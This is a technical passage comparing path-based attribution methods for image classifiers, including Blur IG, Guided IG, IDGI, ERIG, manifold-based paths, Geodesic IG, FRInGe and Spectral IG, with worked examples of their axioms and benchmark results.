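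The same mechanism lets Blur IG score the black parts of a killer whale, which score zero under IG with a black baseline. Blurring mixes in light from their surroundings, so they change along the path. These useful scores are hard to tell from the effects of stray light because the final map adds the contributions from all scales. Separate maps for different ranges of σ can help, since they show at which blur levels a dark pixel gained its score.

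### What the blur path keeps and loses

Blur IG is a path method because its path depends on the image but not on the model. It therefore satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom and implementation invariance. It also satisfies completeness, with the most blurred image as the baseline. Sarpong and Commey say that the scores are no longer additive in the original pixels, but their comparison of path methods correctly lists completeness as satisfied.

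Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness does not imply Sensitivity(a) when a feature can reverse direction along the path. But the axiom applies only if the two ends of the path differ in exactly one pixel, which cannot happen with Blur IG away from the edges of the picture. Blurring moves brightness around without changing the total, apart from any loss at the edges, so a change in one pixel must be balanced by changes in others.

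Blur IG does not preserve symmetry. In the example above, swapping x₁ and x₂ does not change the product x₁x₂, and both pixels are 0 in the input and the baseline. Yet one score is positive and the other negative. The scores differ because a pixel's path depends on its neighbours, and x₁ is closer to the bright point.

Xu and colleagues reply that symmetry preservation makes sense only for inputs without geometry, because it does not depend on where the features are, whereas Blur IG relies on conditions that use the layout of the image. Xu and colleagues combine these conditions with a claim that only path methods satisfy certain axioms, but Lundstrom and colleagues found that claim to be false as stated. The reply is partly convincing, because swapping two pixels in a photograph nearly always alters the edges and textures around them, so few pairs of pixels are interchangeable for a real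 classifier. But it does not account for the example, where the model treats the two pixels identically and their scores differ only because of how the method blurs the picture.

### Is the baseline gone?

Xu and colleagues state that Blur IG eliminates the baseline parameter. The user no longer supplies a reference image, but the path still starts from a blurred image, and the scores are still relative to the model's output on that image. The user has to choose the maximum blur, which Xu and colleagues say should remove all information from the image.

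If the maximum σ is too low, the path misses some of the evidence. A path that started at σ = 3 would omit most of the attribution for the steel arch bridge. The completeness check would not reveal this, because the scores would still sum to the smaller difference in output. A better check is to run the model on the most blurred image and confirm that its output for the class is near zero.

With enough blur, the choice of σ hardly matters, but the baseline is then close to a uniform image in the average colour of the original. This baseline still affects what the method can explain. If a model's output depended only on the average greenness of a photograph, that output would be the same at every blur level, and the scores would sum to zero. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a bias of this kind. In a picture of a baboon, Blur IG emphasised the shape of the head and limbs, while IG with a greyscale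 copy as its baseline focused on the animal's pink face and bottom.

*IG2* (2024) argues that the baseline depends entirely on the image being explained, so it contains no information about what other classes look like or what the model would need to see to change its prediction. Blur IG shows only which details raised the output as they were restored to this image.

Some software starts IG from a blurred image but doesn't follow the blur path. Google Cloud's documentation describes an option that lets the user set the σ of a blurred baseline, then follows a straight line from that baseline to the sharp image. The documentation cites Blur IG as the motivation, but the two methods give different scores. Halfway along the straight line, the image is an equal mixture of the blurred and sharp versions, so coarse and fine details return together and the scores can't be separated by scale.

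Blur IG also requires features with a meaningful arrangement. Averaging neighbouring pixels produces a coarser picture, but the columns of a patient's record have no such arrangement, and averaging age with blood pressure would produce a meaningless number. *IG2* therefore describes Blur IG as unsuitable for tabular data.

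## Guided Integrated Gradients: a path chosen by the model's gradients

Unlike Blur IG, Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG) uses the model's gradients to choose the path. At each step, it changes only the pixels to which the output is least sensitive. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues proposed it in *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) to remove the specks that IG scatters over the background of an image. They also defined adaptive path methods, the wider class to which it belongs.

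### How irrelevant pixels collect scores

Along IG's straight path, the output's rate of change is the sum over all pixels of each pixel's derivative times its change from baseline to input. Positive and negative terms can cancel, so this rate can be close to zero even when the derivatives are large, but each term still counts toward its own pixel's score. Suppose two pixels each rise by 1 along the path, and their derivatives are 2 and −2 from α = 0.3 onwards. Over that stretch the output stays flat, but the pixels' scores change by 1.4 and −1.4. These changes sum to zero, so the completeness check does not detect them.

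Kapishnikov and colleagues found that, for one photograph, the output barely changed from about α = 0.3 to the end of the path, while the gradient stayed large. More generally, they found that the gradient was about ten times larger than the rate of change along the path. They explain that every point on the line has close neighbours with very high and very low outputs, so the output must change steeply in directions the path does not take.

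A pixel's stray contributions often add up along the path instead of cancelling, because if its derivative is misleading at one point, it tends to be similar at the next.

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani and colleagues had already limited the noise from the saturated part of the path by splitting the path into segments. Kapishnikov and colleagues agree that saturation matters, but add that any path chosen without regard to the model can pass through steep regions. They present this as one of several sources of noise, which also include the choice of baseline and approximating the integral with a sum.

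### The ideal path and the greedy one

The ideal path would minimise the total size of all contributions:

ℓ_noise = Σᵢ ∫₀¹ |∂F/∂xᵢ (γ(α)) × γᵢ′(α)| dα

This is the usual path integral with an absolute value inside, so contributions of opposite sign no longer cancel. In the two-pixel example, the flat stretch adds 2.8 to ℓ_noise and nothing to the output. By completeness, ℓ_noise is at least the size of the output change, and the two are equal when no two contributions have opposite signs.

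Paths that minimise ℓ_noise can give different attributions. For the function x₁x₂, the diagonal path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and the two paths along the edges all reach the minimum of 1, but each gives a different attribution.

Finding the minimum would also require knowing the network's output at every possible input. Guided IG therefore follows a greedy rule that uses only the current gradient. A feature is unfinished if it has not yet reached its value in the input. At each point of the path, the unfinished features with the smallest absolute derivative move towards their final values at speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, while all other features stay fixed.

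Moving one pixel value at a time would take too long for an image, so the practical algorithm moves a tenth of them. With T steps, each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Select the 10% of pixel values with the smallest absolute derivatives, counting only unfinished ones.
3. Move the selected values towards their final values, each by the same fraction of its remaining distance, until the total remaining distance has fallen by 1/T of the original total. If the selected values all arrive before then, select the next group using the same gradient.
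4. Add to each value's score its derivative times the distance it moved.

With 200 steps and the distance spread evenly over the pixel values, the first group moves only 5% of the way before the algorithm computes a new gradient.

A function of two features shows how the order can remove a stray score:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3x₁(1 − x₁)x₂, from (0, 0) to (1, 1)

Feature 2 has no effect when x₁ is 0 or 1, but it does in between. IG's path passes through those intermediate values, so its scores are (0.5, 0.5). Guided IG moves feature 2 first, because the derivative with respect to feature 2 is 0 while x₁ is 0, and then moves feature 1, which gives scores of (1, 0).

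However, the greedy rule does not always reduce ℓ_noise. In this example, ℓ_noise is 1.50 on the straight line and 1.67 on Guided IG's path. The path that moves feature 1 first has the minimum, which is 1. Guided IG still gives more sensible scores here than the straight line, even though its path has a higher ℓ_noise, the quantity the method was motivated by reducing.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, plotted the output of real models along each path, averaged over 100 examples from each of three datasets (photographs, handwritten digits and questions). Guided IG's path avoided the saturated region that the straight line crosses. Their own method, which also uses the model to choose the baseline, left that region faster. They attribute the difference to a rule that Guided IG's path must stay inside the box with the baseline and the input at opposite corners.

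### A longer path and a slower computation

Each feature only moves towards its final value, so Guided IG's path stays inside the box and is as long as the straight line when length is measured as the sum of the changes in all features. In Euclidean distance, it can be up to √N times as long for N features, just as walking along the edges of a cube takes longer than crossing it diagonally.

The path reaches this limit if all features move the same distance, one after another. For an image with 150,528 values, the factor would be 388. If a tenth of the values move at a time, over equal distances, the factor is only √10, or about 3.2.

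Guided IG's greater drawback is its computation time. All the points on IG's path are known in advance, so a graphics processor can evaluate many of them at once. Each point on Guided IG's path depends on the gradient at the previous one, so the steps for a single image have to run in sequence, although several images can still be processed in parallel. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) timed both methods on the image classifier ResNet101. Guided IG took 31.7 milliseconds per step and IG took 1.6. At those rates, 200 steps take 6.3 seconds with Guided IG and 0.3 seconds with IG.

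### Anchors and the retina test

A path far from the straight line is more likely to pass through off-manifold inputs. Kapishnikov and colleagues first add a penalty to the objective for the path's accumulated distance from the straight line. In practice, they instead make the path pass through K evenly spaced points on that line, called anchors. The algorithm runs Guided IG separately on each of the K + 1 segments and adds the scores. As K grows, the path approaches IG's. Since the anchors are known in advance, software could also process the segments in parallel and recover some of the lost speed.

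Anchors made a large difference in a test on 165 photographs of retinas, using an Inception-v4 network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random pixel inside the region marked by human annotators scores higher than a random pixel outside it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. All the path methods in the table started from a black baseline.

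| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Edge detector, which ignores the model | 0.643 |
| IG | 0.833 |
| Guided IG, no anchors | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, 10 anchors | 0.850 |
| Guided IG, 20 anchors | 0.863 |
| Guided IG, 40 anchors | 0.865 |

Without anchors, Guided IG did worse than a simple edge detector. This may be because some pixels in its intermediate images are at full brightness while others are still black, which could create spots and edges that resemble disease. With a black baseline, each anchor is a darkened copy of the whole photograph and still looks like a retina.

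The evidence that Guided IG outperforms IG is weaker than the evidence that leaving out anchors harms it. With 20 anchors, Guided IG scores 0.030 higher than IG, but only 0.001 higher when the scores are averaged over two random baselines (0.792 versus 0.791). On ImageNet photographs, anchors slightly lowered the AUC. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a reasonable default, but they base this on the same experiments, so it needs to be checked again on new kinds of images.

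### Small changes can move half the credit

Guided IG is not linear, because adding two models together can change the path. An example is F = x₁x₂ and G = cx₁, where c is a small positive number and the path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

The derivatives of F are x₂ and x₁. They are equal at the start, so both features move together along the diagonal and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). The derivatives of G are c and 0, so feature 2 moves first, and the scores are (c, 0). Linearity would require the scores of F + G to be (0.5 + c, 0.5).

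The derivatives of F + G are x₂ + c and x₁. At the start these are c and 0, so feature 2 moves first. Its derivative stays at 0 while x₁ is 0, so it moves all the way to 1 and gets an attribution of 0. Feature 1 then moves with a derivative of 1 + c, and the attribution is (1 + c, 0).

As c approaches 0, this attribution approaches (1, 0), but at c = 0 it jumps to (0.5, 0.5). Adding cx₂ instead of cx₁ gives (0, 1 + c). With c = 0.001, x₁x₂ + cx₁ and x₁x₂ + cx₂ differ by at most 0.001 anywhere between the baseline and the input, yet Guided IG gives all the credit to feature 1 in the first model and to feature 2 in the second. IG's scores for each feature differ by only 0.001 between the two models.

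A small change in the input can cause the same jump. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1.001), feature 2 has slightly further to go, so it moves slightly faster. Once it is ahead, it has the smaller derivative and continues alone, which gives the attribution (1.001, 0). At (1.001, 1), the attribution is (0, 1.001).

Myana and colleagues note that Guided IG's attributions are discontinuous, so they left it out of a test in which an attacker uses gradients to find the most damaging change to an image. They included it in a test with random changes, where the largest shift in the map was smaller for Guided IG than for IG on all six networks. Relative to the size of the map and of the change in the image, however, the shift was larger for Guided IG on four of the six. On ResNet101, for example, the relative shift was 88 for Guided IG and 30 for IG.

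Anchors shrink the jump because they keep returning the path to the diagonal. With K anchors and a very small c, feature 2 receives K/(2(K + 1)) of the credit for F + G. Twenty anchors give (0.524, 0.476), so the jump at c = 0 falls from 0.5 to 0.024. This is a reason to use anchors even on photographs where the free path gets a slightly better AUC.

### Does Guided IG preserve symmetry?

Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that Guided IG satisfies symmetry. If swapping two features never changes F, their derivatives are equal whenever their values are equal, so the rule selects both features or neither. Since the features also start and end at the same values, they stay equal along the whole path and receive equal scores.

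The exact Guided IG rule preserves symmetry, a property that concerns only features the model treats alike. Sarpong and Commey state that Guided IG loses symmetry because a path shaped by the gradients no longer treats such features alike, but this argument fails because the gradients also treat them alike.

Their description of the rule is also reversed. They write that the path avoids regions of low gradient and follows the steepest absolute derivative, but the published algorithm moves the features with the smallest derivatives. The two rules can produce very different attributions. For x₁x₂ + cx₁ with a small c, always moving the feature with the larger derivative would keep the features almost equal and give each about half the credit, while the published rule gives all of it to feature 1.

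Whether an implementation preserves symmetry depends on how it handles tied derivatives. The published pseudocode selects every feature whose derivative is at or below a threshold, so it selects tied features together. A program that selects exactly 10% of the features would sometimes have to choose between tied ones, perhaps by the order of the pixels in memory.

Even with a threshold, rounding can make two equal derivatives differ in the last digit. For x₁x₂, the symmetric path is unstable and magnifies this error, because the feature that gets ahead has the smaller derivative and therefore moves again. The attributions end up close to (1, 0) or (0, 1). The proof is correct, but it assumes exact arithmetic.

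### Completeness at a corner

Like IG, Guided IG satisfies the dummy axiom and, for smooth functions, completeness. It also keeps implementation invariance, because its path depends only on the function's gradients.

In a ReLU network, crossing a corner at a single point doesn't affect the path integral, but a path chosen for small derivatives can run along the corner. Zhuo and Ge use max(x₁, x₂ − 1) as a toy example. From (0, 0) to (3, 3), its output rises from 0 to 3.

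Feature 2 moves first, with a derivative of 0, until x₂ − 1 equals x₁. From there, the smaller of the two terms always has a derivative of 0, so the algorithm moves that term's feature until the term becomes the larger one, then switches to the other feature. The output rises by 2 during this zigzag, but neither feature receives any attribution for it because the algorithm multiplies every movement by a derivative of 0. Once feature 2 reaches its final value, feature 1 receives a score of 1 for the last part of its path.

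The final scores are (1, 0), which sum to 1 instead of 3, and taking more steps does not correct the sum. If the corner is slightly rounded and the steps are small enough to follow the curve, the scores are about (2, 1) and the sum is correct. It is unclear how often this error matters in a large network, but comparing the sum with the change in output, as is usual, would reveal it.

### The closed-path test

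No one knows the correct attribution for a photograph, so Kapishnikov and colleagues chose paths that return to their starting point, for which the correct attribution is known.

The Guided Integrated Gradients paper defines the true attribution as the average over all possible paths. If the paths start and end at the same input A, this average is zero for every feature, because each path has a reverse whose scores cancel it. For any one of these paths, completeness guarantees only that the scores of all features sum to zero, so the score of a single pixel can still be far from zero.

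The test applied each method to the three legs of a route from an image A to B, then to C and back to A, and added the scores. It used 50 random routes for each of 200 ImageNet images, 10,000 in all. The table shows the mean squared error of the individual scores.

| Network | IG | Guided IG | IG's error as a multiple of Guided IG's |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.2 |
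| Inception | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.1 |
| ResNet | 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 |

A method that avoids large gradients has an advantage here, since its contributions on each leg tend to be small and the test penalises large totals. But it can still do worse than IG. For x₁x₂ + cx₁ with a small c, Guided IG gives about (1, 0) on the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and about (−0.5, −0.5) on the way back. The round trip leaves errors of 0.5 and −0.5, while IG's scores cancel exactly. The lower error on real networks is therefore a real finding about how much noise accumulates.

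However, the test cannot show that the remaining scores are on the right pixels. A method that gave every pixel an equal share of the change in output, without using the gradient, would satisfy completeness and have zero error on every closed path, but its saliency maps would be blank.

### Keeping the path and reweighting the gradient

The diagnosis also suggests a remedy that leaves the path alone. If noise builds up where the output is flat, a method can divide up the actual change in output at each step, so that a step with no change contributes nothing. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, took this approach with Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), which works with any version of IG that uses a sum over steps. With gᵢ for the derivative with respect to feature i at step k, and x⁽ᵏ⁾ for the k-th point on the path,

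IDGIᵢ = Σₖ (gᵢ² / Σⱼ gⱼ²) × [F(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − F(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)]

Geometrically, the squares arise because the shortest small move that changes the output by a given amount follows the gradient. This move changes each feature in proportion to gᵢ, and multiplying that change by the derivative gᵢ gives a contribution proportional to gᵢ².

In the earlier example with derivatives of 2 and −2, IDGI gives both pixels a score of 0 over the flat stretch, while IG gives them 1.4 and −1.4. IDGI's weights at each step sum to 1, so its scores sum exactly to the total change in output for any number of steps, whereas IG's sum is only approximate.

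However, IDGI loses some information. At each step, all features' scores have the same sign as the output change, so a feature that lowers the output can receive a positive score. For 3x₁ − x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG gives (3, −1) and IDGI gives (1.8, 0.2). IDGI also doesn't multiply by the feature's own change, so a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input can receive a nonzero score. For x₁ + x₂ from (0, 5) to (1, 5), each feature gets 0.5 although only x₁ changed.

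Yang and colleagues report that adding IDGI to three IG-based methods produced large improvements on many measures. Myana and colleagues later compared IDGI with plain IG on six ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers. They revealed pixels in order of their scores and recorded how quickly the classifier's confidence rose, then removed pixels in the same order and recorded how quickly it fell. IDGI did better than IG on both tests with all six classifiers, but its maps covered little of the object because squaring concentrates the attribution in a few extreme pixels.

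Myana and colleagues' own method, entropy-regularized IG (ERIG), softens these weights:

ERIGᵢ = Σₖ [exp(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ)] × [F(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − F(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)]

These are the most even (maximum-entropy) weights that still put a required amount of emphasis on features with large squared gradients. A small temperature τ concentrates the weight on the features with the largest squared gradients, and a large τ spreads it almost equally. Myana and colleagues tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and settled on τ = 3.

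They also derive a bound on how much the attribution can change when the input changes slightly. One part of the bound reflects the change in the model's output along the path and does not depend on τ. The other part reflects changes in the weights and is proportional to 1/τ.

ERIG scored about the same as IDGI in the tests that reveal and remove pixels, but its maps overlapped more with the object and were far more stable. Under random changes to the image, the largest shift in the ResNet101 map was 0.00009 for ERIG, 0.010 for IDGI and 0.69 for IG.

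Part of this stability comes from the even weights. As τ grows, ERIG approaches giving every pixel an equal share, which is very stable but uninformative. Myana and colleagues acknowledge that a high τ makes features harder to tell apart, and warn that stability and low noise do not prove that an explanation is faithful. ERIG's lead is also much smaller on the relative measure, which accounts for the size of the map. For one vision transformer, ERIG scored 4.9, compared with 7.1 for Blur IG, the next best method.

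ERIG also violates the dummy axiom, because a feature with a derivative of 0 still gets a weight of exp(0) = 1 before normalisation. For F(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ from (0, 0) to (1, 1), with τ = 3, the unused feature x₂ gets a score of 0.14.

Neither form of reweighting is linear, but both avoid the jump that Guided IG makes in the earlier example. The table again uses F = x₁x₂ and G = cx₁ with c = 0.1, and ERIG uses τ = 3.

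| Method | F | G | F + G | Scores of F and G added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0) | (0.6, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.5) |
| Guided IG | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0) | (1.1, 0) | (0.6, 0.5) |
| IDGI | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0) | (0.65, 0.45) | (0.6, 0.5) |
| ERIG | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.56, 0.54) | (0.55, 0.55) |

IDGI departs from linearity by about c/2 here, so its departure shrinks toward 0 as c does, while Guided IG's stays at 0.5. ERIG departs even less than IDGI, but it assigns almost half the credit for G to a feature that G does not use.

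Myana and colleagues also tried restoring the lost signs by multiplying each ERIG weight by the sign of its derivative. Contributions from background pixels then tended to cancel along the path, and the maps overlapped better with the objects on all six classifiers. But the signed maps did worse in every test that revealed or removed pixels, and their scores no longer sum to the change in output.

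## Paths that stay close to real data

Every path from a baseline to a photograph passes through artificial images, and the scores depend on the model's gradients at those images. The path determines how strange these images look. The table describes the halfway image on four paths and gives the values of two neighbouring pixels on a plain wall, both 0.8 in the original photograph.

| Path | Halfway image | The two wall pixels |
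|---|---|---|
| IG from black | A dimmed photograph | 0.4 and 0.4 |
| GradientSHAP | Two photographs blended | 0.5 and 0.7 |
| Blur IG | A blurred photograph | About 0.8 and 0.8 |
| Guided IG | A patchwork of finished and unfinished pixels | 0.8 and 0 |

In the GradientSHAP row, the second photograph has values of 0.2 and 0.6 at these pixels, so a faint edge from that photograph crosses the wall.

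A classifier's training data most likely included something like the dimmed photograph, because training sets include underexposed pictures and many training recipes vary the brightness at random. Slightly blurred pictures are common too, but images on the blur path are usually much blurrier. If the path runs to σ = 50 in even steps of variance, the halfway image has a σ of about 35, which leaves only smears of colour in a picture 224 pixels wide. Blends are rare outside mixup, a technique that trains models on them. The patchwork is probably the least familiar of the four, since photographs rarely contain scattered black pixels.

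### Why gradients at unfamiliar inputs can mislead

Training corrects a model's outputs on the training data and constrains them much less elsewhere. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and a model computes

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂)²

The second term is zero for every real input, so the training data do not constrain c. On the diagonal path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which stays within the data, the scores are (1, 0). If the path changes x₂ first, they are (1 − c, c), or (−4, 5) for c = 5. Both pairs sum to 1, but the second mostly reflects behaviour that no real input triggers.

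Even when the path stays on the data manifold, the scores can still depend on how the model behaves off it. The model x₁ + c(x₁ − x₂) also agrees with x₁ on all real inputs, but its scores on the diagonal are (1 + c, −c), or (6, −5) for c = 5. Each score uses the derivative with respect to one feature, and changing one feature alone moves the input off the manifold.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, therefore compared the direction of the attribution itself with the tangent space, the set of directions in which real data vary around a point. Across five image datasets, including chest X-rays and retinas, attributions closer to the tangent space tended to match human perception better. In a user study in the paper's 2022 version, participants judged the tangent part of an attribution for handwritten digits more structured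 than the rest. This is evidence about how maps look to people, and a map can look meaningful without describing the model accurately.

### Manifold IG: the shortest route through generated images

To follow a data manifold, a method needs a description of it. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2024) used a variational autoencoder (VAE). The VAE's encoder network compresses an image's 110,592 pixel values into a latent code of 9,216 numbers, and its decoder network turns a code back into an image. The method treats the images that the decoder can produce as the manifold.

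The simplest path is a straight line from the baseline's code to the input's code, with every point decoded into an image. Equal steps between codes can produce very unequal changes in the image, however, and the decoded path can take a detour. Manifold IG instead looks for a geodesic, the shortest route through the decoded images. For codes z₀, …, z_T and decoder D, it minimises

E = (T/2) × Σₖ ‖D(zₖ₊₁) − D(zₖ)‖², for k = 0, …, T − 1

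The algorithm starts from the straight line between the codes and keeps both ends fixed. It then adjusts the codes in between, for up to 300 rounds, so that each decoded image moves towards the average of its two neighbours. The gradient printed in the paper lacks a minus sign, so code that copies it would move the images the wrong way. The scores are the usual path integral along the decoded images.

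Zaher and colleagues tested Manifold IG on photographs of pets and flowers. On the pets, its infidelity was 1.86, compared with 4.30 for IG averaged over noisy inputs and 7.65 for IG. They also altered images to make IG produce a misleading map, and measured how similar each method's maps were before and after the change, on a scale where 1 means identical. On ResNet18, Manifold IG scored 0.91 and IG scored 0.48. But the attack exploited IG's straight path, and they acknowledge that someone could design an attack against Manifold IG.

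The set-up also limits how far these results apply to ordinary classifiers. Zaher and colleagues trained the classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions of the photographs. They also added plain black and plain white images to the VAE's training data, because it could not otherwise reproduce the baselines. As a result, a black image lies on this "manifold" even though it looks nothing like a pet.

### Manifold-Aligned Guided IG

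Manifold IG's path ignores the classifier, so it can still cross regions where the gradient is noisy. Guided IG avoids large gradients but leaves the manifold. In the example with two equal features, moving x₂ alone departs from the diagonal immediately. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this point and criticise anchors for returning the path to the straight line that Guided IG was supposed to avoid. Their method applies the greedy rule to latent codes instead of pixels:

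1. Encode the baseline and the input.
2. Decode the current code and compute the classifier's gradient at the resulting image. Pass this gradient back through the decoder to get a derivative for each number in the code.
3. Move the numbers with the smallest absolute derivatives part of the way towards their values in the input's code, and leave the others unchanged.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of steps.
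5. Multiply the pixel gradients by the pixel changes between successive images, and add up the results.

One number in the code usually affects many pixels, so each step changes them together. In the two-feature example, a decoder D(z) = (z, z) takes only one number as input, so the path stays on the diagonal.

In the published algorithm, a feature whose derivative stays large can remain unchanged until the last step, when the path jumps to the input. The algorithm then uses a single gradient for the whole jump, which could make the sum inaccurate, although the completeness check would detect this.

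Kim, Lim and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier path methods in experiments on ImageNet and datasets of pets and flowers, using VGG16, ResNet18 and InceptionV1. All three classifiers date from the mid-2010s, so the results provide little evidence of how the method performs on newer architectures.

### What the generator adds to the explanation

The main objection to both methods is that the attribution depends on the generator as well as the classifier. In the earlier example F = x₁x₂, with a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the decoder D(z) = (z, z) gives scores of (0.5, 0.5). The decoder D(z) = (z, z²) has the same endpoints but gives (1/3, 2/3). The classifier is the same in both cases, and a reader can't tell from the second map that the decoder caused the difference.

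A generator can also hide a fault in the classifier. Suppose a network detects pneumonia from a small hospital label in the corner of the X-ray, and the VAE fails to reproduce such labels. The label never appears on a path of only decoded images, so it cannot be credited even though the network relies on it. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, raise the general concern that restricting a path to plausible data may obscure a model's biases.

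Reconstruction error causes a separate problem with completeness, because Manifold IG's path runs between the decoded versions of the baseline and the input, not the originals. If the model's class probability is 0.9 for the photograph, 0.7 for its reconstruction and 0 for the decoded baseline, the scores sum to 0.7.

Training the classifier on reconstructions, as Zaher and colleagues did, should reduce this gap, but the explanation then applies to the new classifier, which doesn't help someone who has to explain a model already in use. Kim, Lim and colleagues instead replace the first and last decoded images with the true baseline and input. This restores the correct total but adds a direct jump in pixel space at each end of the path, which may not follow the manifold.

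Their analysis assumes a perfect autoencoder, which reproduces every real image exactly and generates nothing else. They reply that imperfect VAEs, such as those in latent diffusion models, are still useful guides, but concede that these give no strict guarantee of staying on the true manifold. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) gives the reply some support by showing that the VAE from the image generator Stable Diffusion closely reproduced small images from a dataset it had not been trained on. This shows only that real images lie near something the decoder can produce. A path also needs the codes between two real images to decode into realistic images, which good reconstructions do not establish.

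For some data, a path can consist entirely of real examples. In *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025) follow the shortest paths between nodes in a graph, so every point has the features of an actual node. However, each step is a large jump, and the method uses only one gradient for it. Simpson and colleagues also combine the scores from all the shortest paths, but they claim completeness only for each path separately.

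### Geodesic IG and FRInGe: distance in the model's output

The geodesics of Salek and Enguehard need no generator because they measure a path's length by how the model responds along it. Their method, Geodesic IG, defines length as

L = ∫₀¹ |d/dα F(γ(α))| dα

This length is the total rise and fall of the output along the path. If the output goes from 0 up to 0.6, down to 0.4 and up to 1, the length is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.4. The definition doesn't refer to data, so a short path may still pass through images as strange as Guided IG's patchwork.

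Many paths also tie for shortest under this definition, because every path along which the output never reverses direction has the minimum length. For x₁x₂, the tied paths again include the diagonal and both routes along the edges. Salek and Enguehard acknowledge that shortest paths are not unique where the gradient is zero, but these ties also occur where it is non-zero.

They propose another axiom, no-cancellation completeness, which requires the absolute values of the scores to sum to the absolute change in output. They claim that a path satisfies it exactly when it is a geodesic, but a linear model is a counterexample. For f(x) = x₁ − x₂, every path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives the scores (2, −1). Their absolute values sum to 3 while the output changes by 1, so even the straight line, which is a geodesic, violates the axiom. The axiom is also a doubtful goal, because a feature that lowers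 the output should have a negative score.

In practice, Geodesic IG uses approximations that penalise steep gradients in any direction, which breaks many of the ties. For data with few features, it links each sampled point to its nearest neighbours, gives links through steep regions a high weight, and finds the path with the lowest total weight. For images, it starts with points on the straight line and shifts them to keep both their distance from the line and the gradients small. The printed formula subtracts the gradient term, which would move the path towards steep regions, but the explanation in the text requires adding it. Shifting the points can also move the path's endpoints, so Salek and Enguehard add a penalty to keep them near the baseline and the input.

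The image version of Geodesic IG was tested on 100 photographs with a ConvNeXt classifier by masking the highest-scoring pixels and recording how far the predicted probability fell. The summary score was 0.27 for Geodesic IG, 0.21 for IG, 0.20 for Guided IG and 0.16 for random scores. Geodesic IG's lead over random scores was about twice that of IG, but the comparison has no confidence intervals. Geodesic IG took about 840 seconds per image, compared with 1 second for IG and 5 for Guided IG.

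*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a path that starts at the input and heads towards a prediction that gives every class the same probability, so the user does not choose a baseline image. It measures how far apart two predictions are, across all classes, with the Fisher–Rao distance, a standard measure for probability distributions. Taking the square root of each probability places every prediction on a sphere, where the shortest route between two predictions is an arc. Halfway along this arc from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), the prediction is about (0.72, 0.28).

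The arc supplies a series of target predictions but not the images that would produce them. FRInGe finds these images by repeatedly altering the current one so that the model's prediction approaches the next target. At each step, it limits the change in both the prediction and the pixels, and penalises rough patterns. It then computes the scores from the gradients along this sequence of images.

The last image on the path may not produce a uniform prediction, so the scores sum to the change in the target class's output between the input and that image. Even if the prediction is uniform, the object may still be visible, so a user should check the last image as well as the sum.

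On six ImageNet architectures, FRInGe's clearest gain was in Magnitude Aligned Scoring, a test that takes the sizes of the attribution scores into account. Martino and Tschiatschek describe FRInGe as competitive on infidelity and on tests that perturb pixels. A faster version, FRInGe-B, groups all classes other than the target into one.

### Spectral IG: large patterns before small ones

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, build a path from the image and the baseline alone. They apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to the difference between the two, which splits it into simple patterns:

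x − x′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Here u gives a pattern down the rows, v gives one across the columns, and σ is the strength of their product. Spectral IG restores the strongest patterns first. Pattern i starts to appear at

sᵢ = (1 − ω)(1 − σᵢ/σ₁)

and is complete at sᵢ + ω, where ω controls how much the patterns overlap in time. Kim, Lee and colleagues use ω = 0.4. With strengths of 10, 5 and 1, the patterns start at 0, 0.3 and 0.54. Halfway along the path, the first is complete, the second is half restored and the third has not appeared.

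This order resembles Blur IG's progression from coarse to fine, but it depends on a pattern's strength rather than its size in pixels. Kim, Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the two orders tend to coincide in natural images, but not always. Each intermediate picture has the lowest squared error relative to the full picture that its number of patterns allows. It may still look unrealistic, and early images can consist largely of horizontal and vertical streaks. Kim, Lee and colleagues also stress that a path that is optimal in this sense does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

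They report cleaner maps and better quantitative results than existing path methods on several image datasets. The only extra work is one SVD per image, which adds very little to IG's running time.

### Paths through probability distributions

Reveal-IG, introduced in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026), replaces each point of the path with a probability distribution. The distribution starts as pure noise and gradually narrows around the photograph. Each pixel has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. In the classifier's input units, μ moves from 0 to the pixel's value while σ falls from 1 to 0.25. The method integrates the derivatives of the model's average output with respect to μ and σ.

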